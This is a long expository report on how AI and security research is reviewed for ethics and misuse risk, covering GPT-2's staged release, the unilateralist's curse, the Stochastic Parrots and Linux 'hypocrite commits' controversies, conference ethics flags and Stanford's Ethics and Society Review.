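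*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large AI models, proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would deny them access next time.

Others defended OpenAI's decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research can progress sustainably only if researchers consider how people might misuse what they release. The day after the announcement, fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, posted *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). It set out the case for releasing the model, because that side had received little thoughtful attention. Its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it, and agreed that a proper analysis of misuse needed people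 from several disciplines.

OpenAI withheld the full model, but its method was already public in the technical paper. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's example and adopted staged release for their own models. But later in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers at Brown University, released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy that they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its own full model until November, by which time the restriction could protect very little. OpenAI finished the staged release to give the field a complete test case.

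OpenAI has kept the idea of gradual release. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* quotes a 2026 document in which OpenAI describes expanding its strategy of "iterative deployment" so that society can deal with each level of AI capability in turn.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In 2019, OpenAI began working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups. The Partnership consulted researchers for two years and found little agreement. Some thought the consequences of their research were not their responsibility, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do.

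Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations about what it calls downstream consequences, the effects on society when people apply research.

| Recommendation | Who should act | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Report more about a paper's contribution, consequences and computing power | Researchers | When writing the paper |
| Make it normal to discuss consequences | Researchers | Ideally throughout the project |
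| Review consequences earlier | Research leaders | From the first idea onwards |
| Commend people who identify harms | Research leaders | Whenever someone raises a concern |
| Judge how well authors discuss consequences | Conferences and journals | During peer review |
| Set up a separate review of risky papers | Conferences and journals | After submission, before formal publication |

Only the third recommendation is mainly about timing. A research leader could set up a formal approval process or simply ask about misuse when the team is choosing what to work on. The team could also present its plan at a seminar where some colleagues look for ways to abuse the result and others look for ways to prevent that abuse. If they find a serious danger, the team can still change the project. The Partnership expected that if teams did this, conferences would rarely need to withhold papers.

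The second recommendation also moves the discussion out of the last weeks before a deadline. The sixth sets up a later check for papers that still pose a serious risk, in which experts from several fields would consider whether the authors could remove details, release the work in stages or limit access to the code. The Partnership counted preprints, blog posts and code as publication too, though a conference has no control over those.

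The Partnership admitted that informal early review is less rigorous than review by an ethics board. It also warned that if reviewers punish authors for disclosing risks, authors will hide them, and that a thorough account of possible misuse can help an attacker. It therefore advised conferences not to rely only on the authors' own list of dangers.

Organisations could ignore these recommendations, and the third leaves early review to the team's own superiors. The Partnership encouraged the field to consider an advisory body like the US biosecurity board, but noted that because the board had reversed its advice on bird flu, it was unclear whether the journals would have followed the original advice.

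### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous finding is likely to get out when several laboratories have it, even if each one reviews its own findings conscientiously. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a group of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but the most optimistic member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, which overrides the others' caution.

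The argument does not require anyone to be selfish or reckless. Suppose that *n* groups hold the same harmful finding, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them withhold it is 0.9^*n*, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 41% for five groups and 65% for ten.

Bostrom and colleagues derive the equivalent of the 10% figure from a more general model. Publication has a true value *V*, which is negative if publishing does more harm than good. Each group estimates *V* with a random error and publishes if its estimate is positive. When *V* is negative, each group has a probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*) of publishing by mistake, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. The chance that at least one of *N* groups publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the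 errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each group has about a 16% chance of publishing, and the chance that at least one of four groups publishes is about 50%.

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which each group becomes less willing to act alone. Groups can do this by sharing information and trying to agree, but when the information is dangerous, sharing it may cause the harm they want to avoid. With GPT-2, OpenAI also found it hard to discuss unreleased systems with other laboratories because the conversations involved company secrets and it didn't know whom to contact.

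A group can also correct its judgment without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if every other group has chosen to withhold, so it should estimate the value of publishing as if it knew that all the others had judged it harmful. A sensible bidder at an auction reasons the same way, because winning suggests that everyone else thought the item was worth less. In one of the paper's examples, a group acting alone should publish if its estimate is above zero. With two groups, the best threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and with four it rises to 1.

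### Vetoes, votes and shared mistakes

Requiring every group's consent creates the opposite problem. Suppose a finding is beneficial, and each of five groups has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If any of them can block publication, the chance that the finding stays secret is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a reversed form of the same curse. MIRI's closed retreats came close to requiring unanimous consent, since Soares described ideas leaving the room only with everyone's active support.

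The following figures use the same 10% error rate in both directions.

| Who decides | Harmful finding gets published | Beneficial finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 10% | 10% |
| Any of five can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| All five must consent | 0.001% | 41% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A majority vote does best overall because three groups would have to make the same mistake for it to fail. It works only if the losing side accepts the result, and in 2019 nobody could have required the groups that had replicated GPT-2 to do so. The table also treats both errors as equally bad, although only a decision to withhold can be reversed later. However, outsiders can't ask for a finding to be reconsidered if they don't know it exists.

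The weakest assumption is that the groups judge independently. Researchers at different laboratories often trained at the same universities, read the same papers and compete for the same customers, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If all the groups always reached the same judgment, the chance of a harmful publication would be 10%, however many groups there were. If five groups reached a shared judgment half the time and independent ones the other half, it would be about 25%. Shared mistakes therefore weaken the curse, but they also make a majority vote less effective. In the second case, a vote would let a harmful finding through about 5% of the time, compared with 0.9% if the groups always judged independently.

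The simple formula leaves out the groups' influence on one another. Hugging Face showed restraint with its own models, following OpenAI's example. One group's release can also persuade the rest that secrecy is pointless. And the groups may differ greatly in care. If four groups each had a 2% chance of mistakenly publishing a harmful finding and a fifth had a 30% chance, at least one would publish it about 35% of the time, mostly because of the fifth.

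Some people reject the conclusion as well as the arithmetic. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history does not clearly support their principle. People who acted against the consensus have sometimes done great good. This is a serious objection to a general rule of conformity, though it is weaker for findings whose harm would be large and irreversible. It is strongest when those who want to withhold a finding would benefit from keeping it secret.

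### The Stochastic Parrots dispute

A company that can block dangerous papers can also block embarrassing ones. In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, worked on a paper about very large language models with colleagues and the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender. Google used such models in its search engine. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned of the models' environmental costs, the prejudices they absorb from the internet, and their ability to produce fluent text without understanding it.

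In November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. In early December, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

The two sides gave different accounts of the review. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although the company required two weeks for review. He said they had then submitted it, with approval, before the reviewers could respond. According to Dean, the reviewers found that it overlooked research on making models more efficient and less biased and did not meet Google's standard for publication.

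Gebru's supporters at Google replied that the company did not normally enforce a two-week rule. They cited internal data showing that nearly half of papers went to reviewers with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for gaps in the literature.

Both accounts of the timetable could be accurate. Google may have had a two-week rule that staff routinely ignored, and such a rule is easy to abuse because managers can choose to enforce it only against papers they dislike. Late submission would also explain a request for more time better than a demand to withdraw the paper. Outsiders could at least judge Dean's scientific objections. The conference's peer reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021, though their acceptance does not prove that it covered the literature fully.

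Later that December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, such as analysing faces or sorting people by race or gender. In at least one case, a manager had asked authors to "strike a positive tone". Outsiders could not have learned of the request from the finished paper.

### Tighter controls since 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described more layers of approval and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Some said the company was reluctant to release results that made its Gemini models look worse than a competitor's. They also said DeepMind had stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, partly for fear of seeming hostile.

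DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider field. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it published them after giving the affected developers a chance to fix the flaws. This kind of delay, known as coordinated disclosure, can protect the public, but to outsiders it looks the same as a six-month delay meant to keep a commercial lead.

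In December 2025, WIRED reported a similar complaint about OpenAI's research on jobs. People familiar with the work said the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left in September, wrote in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world itself. OpenAI said it had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research.

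The 2025 reports rely heavily on unnamed employees, who may not know every reason for a decision. Companies can legitimately keep trade secrets and have no duty to publish everything their staff write. They do harm when they leave out the least favourable results and then present their published research as a fair picture of the risks.

In 2021, Partnership on AI noted that it is difficult to tell whether a company is withholding research for safety or to protect its technology. It suggested that authors disclose their funding and any edits their employer made. Such disclosures could have revealed Google's requests for a more positive tone, but they would not reveal a paper that a company had blocked entirely, because there would be no published version to carry the disclosure.

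## 2020 to 2026: Conferences examine ethics when papers are submitted

University teams rarely need anyone's permission to publish, unlike Google's employees, whose managers could block a paper. For many of these teams, conference peer reviewers are the first outsiders to consider the ethics of the work. Since 2020, conferences in AI and computer security have asked authors to write about ethics and given reviewers a way to raise concerns. The security conferences acted partly in response to an experiment on Linux developers. A leading conference had accepted the paper about it without discussing the ethics.

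### The "hypocrite commits" study

Anyone can propose a change to the code of the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, by emailing a patch to its developers. Experienced developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether maintainers would catch patches that seemed to fix a small problem but introduced another, which they called "hypocrite commits". In August 2020 they sent several to the kernel's developers under false names and without asking permission.

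They submitted the resulting paper to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), one of the four leading security conferences.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 to 21 August 2020 | The researchers send patches from two anonymous email accounts. |
| By November 2020 | IEEE S&P accepts the paper. |
| About 21 November 2020 | The authors post the abstract on Twitter. This is the first public release. |
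| 1 December 2020 | Four outsiders ask the conference to reconsider. |
| By 15 December 2020 | The university's ethics board finds that the study was not human subjects research. |
| 20 and 21 April 2021 | The study becomes widely known. Linux developers ban the university from contributing, and its computer science department suspends the research. |
| 24 April 2021 | The researchers apologise to the Linux community. |
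| 26 April 2021 | They withdraw the paper. |

Sources differ on the number of patches. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board listed five, in a timeline that Machek (2021) quoted on the developers' mailing list. IEEE S&P (2021), in its committee's statement, found that three were faulty, one was a genuine fix and one was unrelated to the study. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counted only the four that belonged to the study. All three agree that no faulty patch became part of Linux.

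The researchers and the conference committee gave different accounts of why the patches were not accepted. In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020), the researchers said they had warned the maintainers as soon as one of them replied favourably. The committee found that the maintainers had turned the patches down for various reasons, not necessarily because of the faults. It also found the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and sometimes misleading. The disagreement matters because the researchers' main defence was that they had designed the experiment so that nothing could go wrong.

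None of this came up in peer review. All four reviewers favoured accepting the paper, and their scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. Because the reviewers agreed, the committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting.

The objections began when Wu and Lu posted the abstract of their paper. In a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other signatories told the conference chairs that they saw no sign of an ethics board's approval. Wu and Lu said they had reported their findings to the Linux community before submitting the paper, but the signatories had spoken to members of the kernel's core team who seemed never to have heard of the work.

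The chairs asked Wu and Lu to consult their university's ethics board. According to the conference, this happened after the paper had been accepted and the abstract was public, although Sri Ramulu and colleagues place it during peer review. The board replied that the study was not human subjects research. The chairs and reviewers discussed the paper again and kept it in the programme.

The matter might have ended there if another University of Minnesota project had not sent Linux a batch of poor patches on 6 April 2021. *An update on the UMN affair* (Corbet, 2021) explains that one of the patches came from an experimental tool, and that the kernel's developers suspected they were being tested again. The developers banned the whole university and began rechecking its earlier contributions. The university later said that its researchers had sent the patches in good faith. A reader's comment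 under *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), on the Linux news site LWN, noted that the advisory board thanked 85 developers for the rechecking.

Some developers thought their own side had behaved badly. Machek pointed out that a message of 29 April still described patches from the university as made in bad faith, although nobody at the university had deceived the developers in 2021. He asked whether the developers owed the university an apology.

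The three faulty patches were each under five lines long, so the few maintainers who read them spent little time on it. The loss of trust did far more harm, and an ethics reviewer who considered only the burden on those maintainers would have missed most of the harm.

In their withdrawal letter, Wu and Lu (2021) said they were withdrawing the paper because they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have other researchers copy its method.

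### Why the ethics board's finding settled so little

The ethics board had decided only whether the study fell within its jurisdiction, but the conference had treated the board's reply as an answer to the objections. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is someone *about whom* a researcher obtains information. Wu and Lu argued that they were studying how Linux handles patches, not how individuals behave, and that they collected no personal data. If that is right, the maintainers were not subjects, even though the researchers had deceived them and used their replies as results.

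Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the chief Linux maintainers, felt he had been "researched on" and was unhappy to learn of it afterwards. Michael Oakes, the university's incoming interim head of research, defended the board in Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021). He had led ethics boards for 20 years and thought it was misguided to apply their procedures to computer science experiments. He wanted university departments to oversee those experiments instead. But he agreed that the researchers should have asked Linux for permission.

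The conference committee examined the documents in April and May and concluded that the researchers had told the board too little about the experiment. A fuller description might not have changed the board's finding, but the chairs had relied on that finding without checking what information it was based on.

The board replied more than three months after the experiment ended. The chairs later called it a mistake to let the authors consult their board so late. The committee added that an international conference can't rely on review boards' findings in any case, because not every author has a board to consult.

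Linux users were not human subjects on any reading of the rule, but a faulty patch that got past the maintainers could have affected them. Committee members never agreed on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but they had no doubt that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected less directly, whom the Menlo Report asks researchers to consider. They also thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky.

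That last claim is debatable, because maintainers who know they are in an experiment may check patches more carefully than usual. The withdrawal letter suggests a better alternative, which is to get approval from the community's leaders first. The leaders could have agreed to the test and stood ready to stop a faulty patch, without warning every maintainer. Employers test staff with fake phishing emails in much the same way, as LWN readers pointed out, and someone in authority normally approves the test.

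The Technical Advisory Board similarly recommended that the university review patches internally before sending them, and offered to work with researchers on a guide to good practice for studying the kernel community.

### Security conferences set up ethics committees

The IEEE S&P committee was preparing to vote on retracting the paper when the authors withdrew it. The committee then announced a new procedure for 2022, modelled partly on one at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. Authors would tick a box if their work involved human subjects, and reviewers would tick another if they had an ethical concern. Every marked paper would go to an ethics committee whose members had experience of research with people. Conferences often call these bodies research ethics committees, but they read finished papers, unlike the university boards of the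 same name.

The new procedure dealt with several failures in the Linux case. A reviewer's passing remark about ethics would now lead to a separate examination, whatever the paper's scores. A university board's approval would not exempt a paper, and the committee could reject even technically strong work if it broke established ethical principles. But the procedure would still have begun only after Wu and Lu had sent their patches.

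Conferences sometimes accept papers despite ethical concerns. One paper submitted to the 2023 USENIX Security Symposium, another of the four leading conferences, described experiments that troubled reviewers. The programme committee demanded major revisions and asked every ethics committee member without a conflict of interest for an opinion. It eventually accepted the paper, and USENIX published a statement that some of the experiments raised significant ethical concerns. SIGCOMM had treated the Encore censorship study similarly eight years earlier.

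For its 2025 meeting, USENIX Security began requiring every paper to discuss ethics. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) introduced new ethics guidelines and gave authors an extra page for this. When submitting, authors had to confirm that they had read the guidelines, had considered the ethics of their research and believed they had done it ethically. They did not have to follow the guidelines exactly, and USENIX called them one possible starting point and encouraged authors to think beyond them. The final version of an accepted paper had to incorporate comments from the reviewers and the ethics committee, so readers could see more of the discussion.

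The 2026 rules are stricter about form. USENIX (2025) requires authors to put the ethics discussion in a separate appendix, and the conference rejects papers without this appendix before review. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* reported that the discussion must also include a "stakeholder-based" analysis, which, like the Menlo Report, starts by identifying everyone the work could affect.

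*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) focuses on that first task and gives worked examples from its authors' own laboratory. It is intended for planning research as well as documenting it afterwards. A list of stakeholders for the Linux study would have included the maintainers, everyone who runs Linux and other researchers at Minnesota who contribute to it. If Wu and Lu had drawn up such a list in July 2020, they might have seen that they were about to experiment on people. A list drawn up just before a conference deadline could only have described what they had already done.

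### What 1,154 security papers discussed

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined how much authors wrote about ethics shortly before USENIX Security required them to. They read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Each conference could reject unethical research, but none required every author to discuss ethics. Three researchers coded the papers by hand, with at least two coding each of the first 460. They coded the rest individually and met twice a week to settle doubtful cases, and the lead author checked a random 10%.

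The study found no discussion of ethics in 839 of the 1,154 papers (73%). Of the other 315, 270 had a separate ethics section and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere in the text.

| Conference in 2024 | Papers | Discuss ethics | Involve human subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 416 | 143 (34%) | 68 (16%) |
| IEEE S&P | 269 | 75 (28%) | 27 (10%) |
| NDSS | 140 | 29 (21%) | 6 (4%) |
| ACM CCS | 329 | 68 (21%) | 15 (5%) |
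| All four | 1,154 | 315 (27%) | 116 (10%) |

The share of papers involving human subjects explains these differences better than the instructions to authors do. Of the papers involving human subjects, 88% discussed ethics, compared with 21% of the rest. NDSS gave authors detailed guidance on ethics and ACM CCS gave very little, yet about a fifth of papers at each discussed it.

Authors most often discussed telling affected parties about a security flaw (257 papers). Many fewer weighed the benefits of the research against its possible harms (159) or explained how they protected people's confidentiality (110). Informed consent appeared in 89 papers, payment of participants in 79, compliance with the law in 56, fairness in 18 and protection of vulnerable people in 11. An ethics board had approved the research in 121 papers.

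The figure of 839 overstates the problem, because most of those papers offered proofs, better system designs or new ways of detecting flaws, and did not report specific flaws or experiments on people. Authors can also think carefully about ethics without writing about it, especially when space is short. The study could not count projects that researchers had dropped for ethical reasons. But when a paper does not discuss ethics, reviewers cannot tell whether its authors were careful.

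### What security researchers said about conference review

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, including people who had reviewed papers, chaired conferences or served on ethics committees. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average. The participants came from the authors' professional networks and had agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably cared about it more than most of their colleagues.

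Most said they considered ethics while designing a study, particularly if it involved people or attacks on live systems. Several had abandoned ideas because they could not find an acceptable way to test them. Their papers included little of this reasoning. Some who worked on more technical subjects said ethical questions arose only when they were writing up their results.

Reviewers had to judge a study by what its authors chose to write. One participant said that a reviewer cannot determine whether research was ethical, only whether the authors "address the ethics issues in their write-up". That is a serious weakness in any system that relies on an ethics section, because good writing may help a team more than ethical conduct does. Another feared that a compulsory section would turn into standard text that nobody takes seriously.

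Participants disagreed about what to do with a good paper from an unethical study. Some favoured immediate rejection, so that other researchers would not copy the method. Others thought the field could learn from such a paper, and that refusing it would achieve little once the harm was done. They generally agreed that a conference should refuse a paper if publication itself would cause harm, for instance by revealing confidential information.

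Reviewers also apply different standards. One participant had met people who considered it unethical to attack an American company's firewall but acceptable to breach China's national firewall, and who still insisted that ethics was clear-cut. Another said an American reviewer had objected to a study because they wrongly assumed that the students in it shared rooms.

Participants who had dealt with conference ethics committees mostly found them helpful, though some committee members lacked the expertise for the papers they received. The more common complaint was that the committees got involved too late. Many participants wanted a field-wide body that researchers could consult while planning a study, but nobody knew who would staff or fund it. Some suggested that this body approve study designs in advance, as happens in parts of psychology.

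Sri Ramulu and colleagues recommend that conferences offer consultations with ethics committee members and hold public discussions of difficult cases. Co-author Tadayoshi Kohno helped chair the USENIX Security ethics committees in 2025 and 2026, so the study is partly an insider's view of the system it assesses.

### AI conferences add impact statements and ethics flags

AI conferences had begun examining ethics slightly earlier. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harm to society. But authors wrote the statement themselves, usually after they had finished the research.

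In 2021, NeurIPS adopted ethics guidelines and had ethics reviewers examine papers that raised concerns. According to a summary in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), it accepted several of these papers on condition that the authors made changes and rejected one on ethical grounds. ICLR's chairs reported screening 190 papers in 2023 that had ethics flags, which are boxes reviewers tick to request a separate examination of a paper's ethics.

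By 2026, the three largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), were using some combination of ethics statements, checklists for authors and flags for reviewers. The number of flagged ICLR submissions in public records rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The conference grew a great deal in the same period, so the increase does not show that reviewers became stricter or that research became more dangerous.

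A flag can affect a paper while the conference is deciding whether to accept it. But most flagged papers are not accepted, and their authors can submit them elsewhere.

### What authors changed after a flag

Nishi and colleagues followed flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or their authors had withdrawn. They chose ICLR because it makes all submissions and reviews public, whereas NeurIPS and ICML release rejected papers only if the authors agree. They gathered 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 reviews, and found 2,498 flagged papers, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn.

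The later versions were hard to find because authors often change a paper's title, summary or list of contributors. The researchers searched a large index of scholarly works and found 6,618 candidates, which they narrowed to 601 by comparing titles, authors, summaries and dates. They then read each pair of papers and kept the 446 they were confident were resubmissions.

For each one, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. Changes to methods included changes to data, models, evaluations or experimental design. Changes to procedures involved consent, oversight, or access to the data or the finished work. If authors only rewrote their claims or their discussion of harms and limitations, the researchers called the change "mainly rhetorical". For example, if a reviewer objected that a dataset contained people's names, removing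 the names would count as a change to methods, while only adding a paragraph about privacy would count as rhetorical.

| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 370 of the 446 cases, or 83%, the authors had not changed the methods or procedures at issue. In the other 76, they had made changes such as adding safety tests, seeking consent or an ethics board's review, removing identifying details, or restricting access to data.

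To understand why, the researchers read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover a range of concerns and outcomes. Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise the paper's score. They left these concessions out of the later version, once the reviewers had no more influence.

Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, while the others wrote about technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, and those who had not raised the concern gave it a 4 or 5. An author would reasonably conclude from such reviews that the paper needed technical improvements to be accepted next time.

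The researchers requested interviews about the 25 papers in spring 2026, and three authors agreed. In the invitation, they asked in neutral terms what had changed between versions, to avoid suggesting an answer. The first author described adding tables and metrics, and thought reviews served mostly "to filter out papers". The second accepted some criticisms as fair but saw review as an "editorial process". That team had cut the disputed material, rewritten the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. The third compared review to a coin flip, and had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results almost unchanged.

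Three volunteers can't represent thousands of authors. The second interview also seems to conflict with the conclusion that authors mostly change how they present their work, because recruiting 5,000 people is substantial new work, whatever prompted it.

### How much the 83% figure can bear

The study traced only 446 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers, or 24%. Some researchers may have abandoned projects among the other 1,411 because of the flag, which would be the strongest effect an ethics review could have. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore have underestimated the influence of flags. Other papers may have changed too much to recognise or never appeared in public again.

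If authors abandoned one in ten of the 1,411 missing papers because of the flag, then review changed what researchers did in another 141 cases, and the share with a real change rises from 17% to 37%. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true one.

The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted. A conference has the most power over these papers because it can require changes as a condition of acceptance. The study also cannot detect researchers who avoided a risky project because they expected reviewers to object.

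Other gaps could make flags look more effective than they are. The 76 teams that changed their research may have done so for reasons unrelated to the flag, such as a technical criticism or a new collaborator, and comparing two versions of a paper doesn't show why it changed.

The researchers also did not measure how often the original concern was justified. A reviewer can misread a paper or object to something its authors already handle properly. Six of the 25 cases that the researchers read closely involved practices already in place before the flag. Leaving the research alone may have been right in such cases, so the 83% may overstate the share of authors who ignored a real problem. The study did not examine how often the same authors changed their methods after a technical criticism, which would have been a useful comparison.

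Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their judgments consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed. Some labels must have been hard to choose, since the same revision can add both a new safety test and a longer discussion of safety.

Even with these doubts, the finding that 217 papers showed no visible response is hard to dismiss. If a concern was mistaken, the authors could easily have added a sentence explaining why. Reviewers at the next conference might never hear of a sound concern that went unanswered.

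### Carrying flags to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, when an earlier one raised ethical concerns about their paper. The authors would give the category of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the matter. The ordinary reviewers would not see the earlier reviews or learn which conference had rejected the paper, so they could still assess the science afresh.

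This would fix a weakness with modest effort. At present, an author can wait out a critical reviewer, which is easy when only one person in the group has raised the concern. If the flag stays attached to the paper, the author has a reason to address it or explain why it is wrong.

The number of cases looks manageable. If the 1,100 papers flagged in 2026 fared like earlier ones, about 800 would not get into ICLR, and perhaps 200 would reappear in a traceable form. ICLR's chairs screened almost that many in 2023. The actual number of resubmissions would be higher, since the study could not find them all, but they would be spread across several conferences.

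Ensuring that declarations are honest is a bigger difficulty. A conference could check a declaration about ICLR against the public reviews, but it could not easily check one about a rejected NeurIPS or ICML paper that its authors had kept private. Conferences would need to share confidential records or trust the authors. Reviewers might also behave differently if they knew that a flag would be disclosed when the paper was resubmitted. Some would hesitate to raise a minor concern, and a hostile reviewer might raise a weak one to make trouble. An independent assessment would reduce the damage from a bad flag, but the paper's authors would still have extra work.

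Nor would the proposal affect a preprint that is already online.

### Reviewing before the experiments

The other main proposal is for conferences to require a short ethics plan early in a project, before authors may submit a full paper. Reviewers would look at the design and data collection while the team could still change them. Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to match reviewers more closely to a paper's subject, since authors tend to dismiss criticism from people who seem to misunderstand the work.

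A reviewer who had seen the Linux plan in July 2020 could have told Wu and Lu to speak to the project's leaders first.

Conferences are not well suited to running such a system. ICLR received an average of about 8,000 submissions a year between 2021 and 2026, and researchers start many more projects than they turn into papers. They often choose a conference late, and they may not want to show an unfinished idea to reviewers who could be competitors. They would also dislike the delay. One security researcher interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues complained of waiting three months for a university ethics board, and in AI another team can publish first in that time.

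The requirement would also be hard to enforce. A team could run its experiments, see whether they worked, and only then file a plan as if it had not started. A conference can reject a paper only after it is submitted, whereas a funder can withhold money before the research begins. Researchers who intend to publish only a preprint or a blog post could ignore the requirement.

Limiting early review to studies that involve people, live systems or dangerous results would make the workload more realistic. About 5% of the ICLR submissions in the study were flagged, so most teams might never need early review. But someone would have to decide which projects qualified, and the obvious choice is the researchers. Wu and Lu would probably have said that theirs did not. They wrote in December 2020 that throughout their study they "honestly did not think this is human research".

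## 2020 to 2026: Universities and health bodies try to review earlier and more broadly

In 2020, Stanford University began requiring AI researchers applying for certain grants to consider how their projects might harm society. Later proposals sought to reform the existing ethics boards at universities and health bodies. Most would have outsiders examine a wider range of risks, but they differed on when the review should happen. In 2026, the World Health Organization (WHO) complained that ethics boards review research too early.

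### How Stanford's Ethics and Society Review works

Most AI research at Stanford went ahead without seeing the university's ethics board. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which gives grants to researchers across the university, therefore added a condition to its funding. Applicants must complete the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), in which a panel of academics considers harm to society, including the long-range effects that US rules tell ethics boards to leave aside. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process they designed:

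1. Applicants attach a statement of one to several pages to their proposal. They describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design applies them.
2. HAI judges the scientific merit of all proposals and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knows the broad field and one from another discipline. They write comments for the team and privately score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals.
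4. The panel either recommends funding or asks the team to respond. The panel's chairs handle the exchange, by email or in a meeting, so that panellists can criticise colleagues anonymously.
5. The panel sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. HAI keeps the final decision and could overrule the panel.

The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. In early rounds, applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring them to say what they would do about it.

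One large grant was for AI tutors that the team would try out in real schools. The panel worried that a tutor designed to keep students engaged would concentrate on those easiest to engage and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poor. It also asked whether schools would replace teachers with the tutors. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with different groups of students and consult experts in educational equity throughout.

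The panel secured a weaker commitment from a team that planned to detect stress in people at work. Employers could use the technology to monitor their staff, but the researchers explained only how they would protect data during the study, not what would happen once a company sold the technology. They eventually promised to describe their privacy protections in every paper. The panel accepted this, although employers could ignore what the papers said.

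### What changed in the first year

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked all six large teams and ten of the seed teams (29%) to respond to its comments. The panel eventually supported every proposal, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, though the small sample makes the 95% confidence interval wide (37% to 77%). All said they would submit to the review again, but 37% of those the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if required.

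Interviews with 16 of the researchers gave a more detailed picture.

| Effect on the project's design | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Could name a concrete change | 4 |
| Too early to name one, but expected the review to shape the project | 6 |
| No change | 5 |
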